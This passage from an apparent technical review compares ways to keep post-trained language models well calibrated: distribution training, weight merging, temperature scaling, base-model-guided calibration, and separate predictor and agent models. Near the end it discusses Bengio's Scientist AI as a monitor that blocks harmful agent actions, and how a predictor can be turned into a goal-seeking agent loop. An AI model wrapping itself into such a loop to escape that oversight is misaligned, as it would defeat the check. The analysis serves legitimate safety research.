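| Loss on free-text answers | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Divergence from target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers in 100 attempts, from a description alone | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |

Spectrum Tuning's gains over the base models are small except in the last row. In that row, the base models produced few valid answers because they often failed to follow the description, and the post-trained models mostly repeated themselves. On free text, Spectrum Tuning only matched the base models.

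The data mattered as well as the format. Training on questions with a single right answer, in the same format, gave a divergence of 0.111, worse than the base models' 0.083. Training on the same number of sequences from the varied collection gave 0.086.

Sorensen and colleagues also started from the post-trained models. The divergence again fell to 0.069, and the loss was only 8% higher on multiple-choice answers and 5% higher on free text than when they started from the base models. For these tasks, further training could recover most of what post-training had removed. This is more encouraging than Li and colleagues' attempt to restore RLHF models' ability to predict documents, but the tasks and models are different.

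Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a strong assistant. The tuned models did about as well as base models on general tests and worse than ordinary post-trained models. They often ignored exact instructions, such as to answer in five words. Like Centaur, they show that fine-tuning can preserve or improve prediction when prediction remains the objective. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best answer and matching a distribution may conflict so strongly that developers need a separate model for each.

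### Averaging the base and post-trained weights

A developer who has both versions of a model can combine them without any more training. The simplest method is to average each weight:

merged weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × post-trained weight.

Merging gives the base model at λ = 0 and the post-trained model at λ = 1. To see why a value in between might reduce overconfidence, suppose that averaging the weights had the same effect as averaging the log probabilities, which is only roughly true. In the earlier example, the base model answers "Yes" to the tomato question with probability 0.5, and training with β = 0.5 raises this to 0.88. Averaging the two models' log probabilities gives 0.73, the same as training with β = 1. Merging would then act like a stronger KL penalty applied after training.

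Hu and colleagues, who found no general alignment tax in their comparison of MMLU-Pro scores, tested values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 on Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Their main results use a version of the method that follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but a straight-line average gave similar scores. The table shows selected results for Gemma 3 12B. IFEval measures whether a model follows formatting instructions, the MATH scores are for only the hardest problems in that set, and a higher ToxiGen score means safer answers.

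| λ | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | ECE, MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the merged model answers more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than either the base or the post-trained model, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is less than half that of the post-trained model. The same is true of Gemma 3 27B at λ = 0.5. The merged model's accuracy is 51.9%, compared with 49.4% for the base model and 47.8% for the post-trained one, and its ECE is 0.219, compared with 0.478 for the post-trained model.

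On these knowledge tests, such merges are more accurate and better calibrated than the post-trained model, as Hu and colleagues say, but they are much worse at following instructions. At λ = 0.4, the 12B model's IFEval score is barely half that of the post-trained model. Hu and colleagues also highlight a Llama 3.1 8B merge at λ = 0.9, which matches the post-trained model on the BBH reasoning tasks (51.0% against 50.7%) and cuts ECE from 0.198 to 0.074. However, it scores 39.2% on IFEval, compared with 73.0% for the post-trained model.

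With the larger Gemma models, a merge that gives the base weights a 10% or 20% share keeps most of the ability to follow instructions and improves calibration a little. The safety score falls more sharply. A 10% share lowered it from 86.4 to 58.2 for Gemma 3 12B and from 82.8 to 58.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. Hu and colleagues argue that merging open models adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. But a company that replaced its assistant with a merged version would still give its users a less safe product.

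Merging can also help a model predict how groups of people answer questions. On SimBench, which tests how well models reproduce the distribution of human answers, the best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for its base model and 18.2 for its post-trained version. Setting λ above 1, which moves the model in the opposite direction, made everything worse. At λ = 2, Gemma 3 12B answered only 11.6% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly.

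The calibration results are fairly strong because they cover three model families and several ways of merging. However, they don't include perplexity, and better calibration on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee better predictions of ordinary text.

### Adjusting confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling changes the probabilities a model gives without changing its weights. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers.

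Temperature scaling keeps the ranking of the answers the same, so it doesn't change accuracy as long as the model gives its top answer, and it can't repair the changes in ranking that the Shannon Game revealed.

A temperature that works for one kind of question may not work for another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four post-trained models. They fitted temperatures either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. They also tested their own method, CALM, which fine-tunes the model on Alpaca while discouraging overly concentrated probabilities. The table shows the calibration error on multiple-choice questions. The last column comes from a different set of test questions, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

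| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM, trained on Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

Temperature scaling worked well on all four models when the temperature was fitted on similar questions, but fitting it on Alpaca made calibration worse on two of them. A developer who knows what users will ask can therefore correct a model's confidence easily, but a general assistant receives too many kinds of question for one temperature to suit them all.

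CALM improved on the uncorrected models in all four cases, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The Llama model lost 2.4 points on the same questions and an average of 5.8 points across five other language tests. These losses conflict with Jin and colleagues' claim that CALM preserves accuracy. Results for the Llama and Mistral models also varied considerably between training runs.

### Using the base model to correct confidence

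Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers. If the base model is well calibrated, a developer can instead use questions whose answers are unknown, and choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence close to the base model's.

Matching a post-trained model's confidence to the base model's can go wrong when the two models disagree. Suppose post-training has taught a model the right answer to a question, but the base model gives that answer a probability of only 10%. Matching the base model would make the post-trained model underconfident in a correct answer. An earlier method, DACA, avoids this by using only questions on which both models give the same answer.

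In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the other questions too. They converted each layer's internal state into probabilities for the answer options. When the base and post-trained models agreed on the answer, their probabilities stayed similar through most of the layers. When they disagreed, the probabilities suddenly moved apart at a middle layer. After that point, very confident post-trained models also settled on their answer unusually uniformly across layers.

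Dual-Align chooses a single temperature for the post-trained model by matching both the base model's final probabilities and how evenly the base model's support for its answer is spread over the later layers. Matching the spread gets more weight on questions where the two models diverge sharply. Because the method only sets a single temperature, the post-trained model keeps its accuracy, and users don't need the base model once the developer has chosen the temperature.

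On multiple-choice questions, Dual-Align reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.108 to 0.029, while DACA reduced it to 0.078. For Qwen2.5 14B, Dual-Align reduced ECE from 0.167 to 0.024, and DACA reduced it to 0.051. Fitting a temperature to known answers gave slightly lower errors than Dual-Align, 0.015 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen. Dual-Align also reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 27B from 0.238 to 0.052.

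These are large improvements for a method that needs no answers, but they don't show that changes in the middle layers cause overconfidence. Luo and colleagues use those layers only to set one number, the temperature, and another way of choosing the same temperature would work equally well. A single temperature may also work poorly on new kinds of question, as it did in the Alpaca test. RLCR and DCPO, by contrast, are applied during reward training.

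### Keeping the predictor and the agent separate

The most direct way to keep a base model's predictions is to leave the base model as it is and train a copy to act. Li and colleagues suggest, but don't build or test, a system that determines when to call each model. The copy would write answers or choose actions, and it could use the base model to predict what happens next.

This approach requires a second model, but it needn't be large. A developer can train a small set of added weights for the agent and leave the original weights unchanged. Centaur was trained this way, though for a different purpose. Switching off the added weights restores the exact base model. Getting the agent to make good use of the predictions is harder. The Qwen team had some success training an agent on tasks simulated by a separate environment model.

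In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a predictor with no goals of its own, which they call Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it in their research. It could also check a separate agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high.

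An objection to this plan is that a predictor can easily become part of an agent. Suppose a program lists three possible commands and uses the predictor to estimate how likely a task is to succeed after each one. The predictor gives probabilities of 20%, 50% and 70%. The program runs the third command, adds the result to the prompt and repeats the process. The whole system chooses the actions most likely to achieve a goal, even though nobody trained the predictor on a reward.

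People can still build an agent from a predictor without goals, so a developer who wants to prevent this also has to control how other programs use the predictor. The two designs still differ, because the predictor's training gives it no incentive to call a command promising because someone wants it to succeed, and a person can ask it about harm without letting it choose any actions. The loop also works only if the predictor knows what would happen after untried commands, which ordinary text often doesn't reveal. How capable such a system would be is unclear, since the case for it rests mainly on argument.

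The table compares all these choices.

| Choice | Effect on prediction | Effect on task success | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Should keep the model closer to its starting point, but perplexity is largely unmeasured | Little change at small weights, slower learning at large ones | Several small comparisons with mixed results |
| Learning from the model's own outputs | Less forgetting than SFT on other people's answers | Similar on the new task | Consistent for one 3-billion-parameter model and a toy classifier |
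| Mixing ordinary text into reward training | Smaller losses on older benchmarks, and better predictions of terminal output | Little loss, or a gain, if the prediction loss has a small weight | One old model and one recent study of agents |
| Training on distributions of answers | Matches or beats the base model | Similar to the base model and below ordinary post-training | Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters |
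| Averaging weights | Restores part of the lost calibration | Often better on knowledge tests, but worse at following instructions and less safe | Three model families, without perplexity |
| Temperature scaling | Better calibration on familiar kinds of question, unreliable on others | None | Four open models |
| Correcting confidence with the base model | Better calibration without known answers | None | Three models on multiple-choice questions |
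| Separate predictor and agent | Leaves the base model's predictions intact | Depends on how well the agent uses the predictions | Mostly argument |
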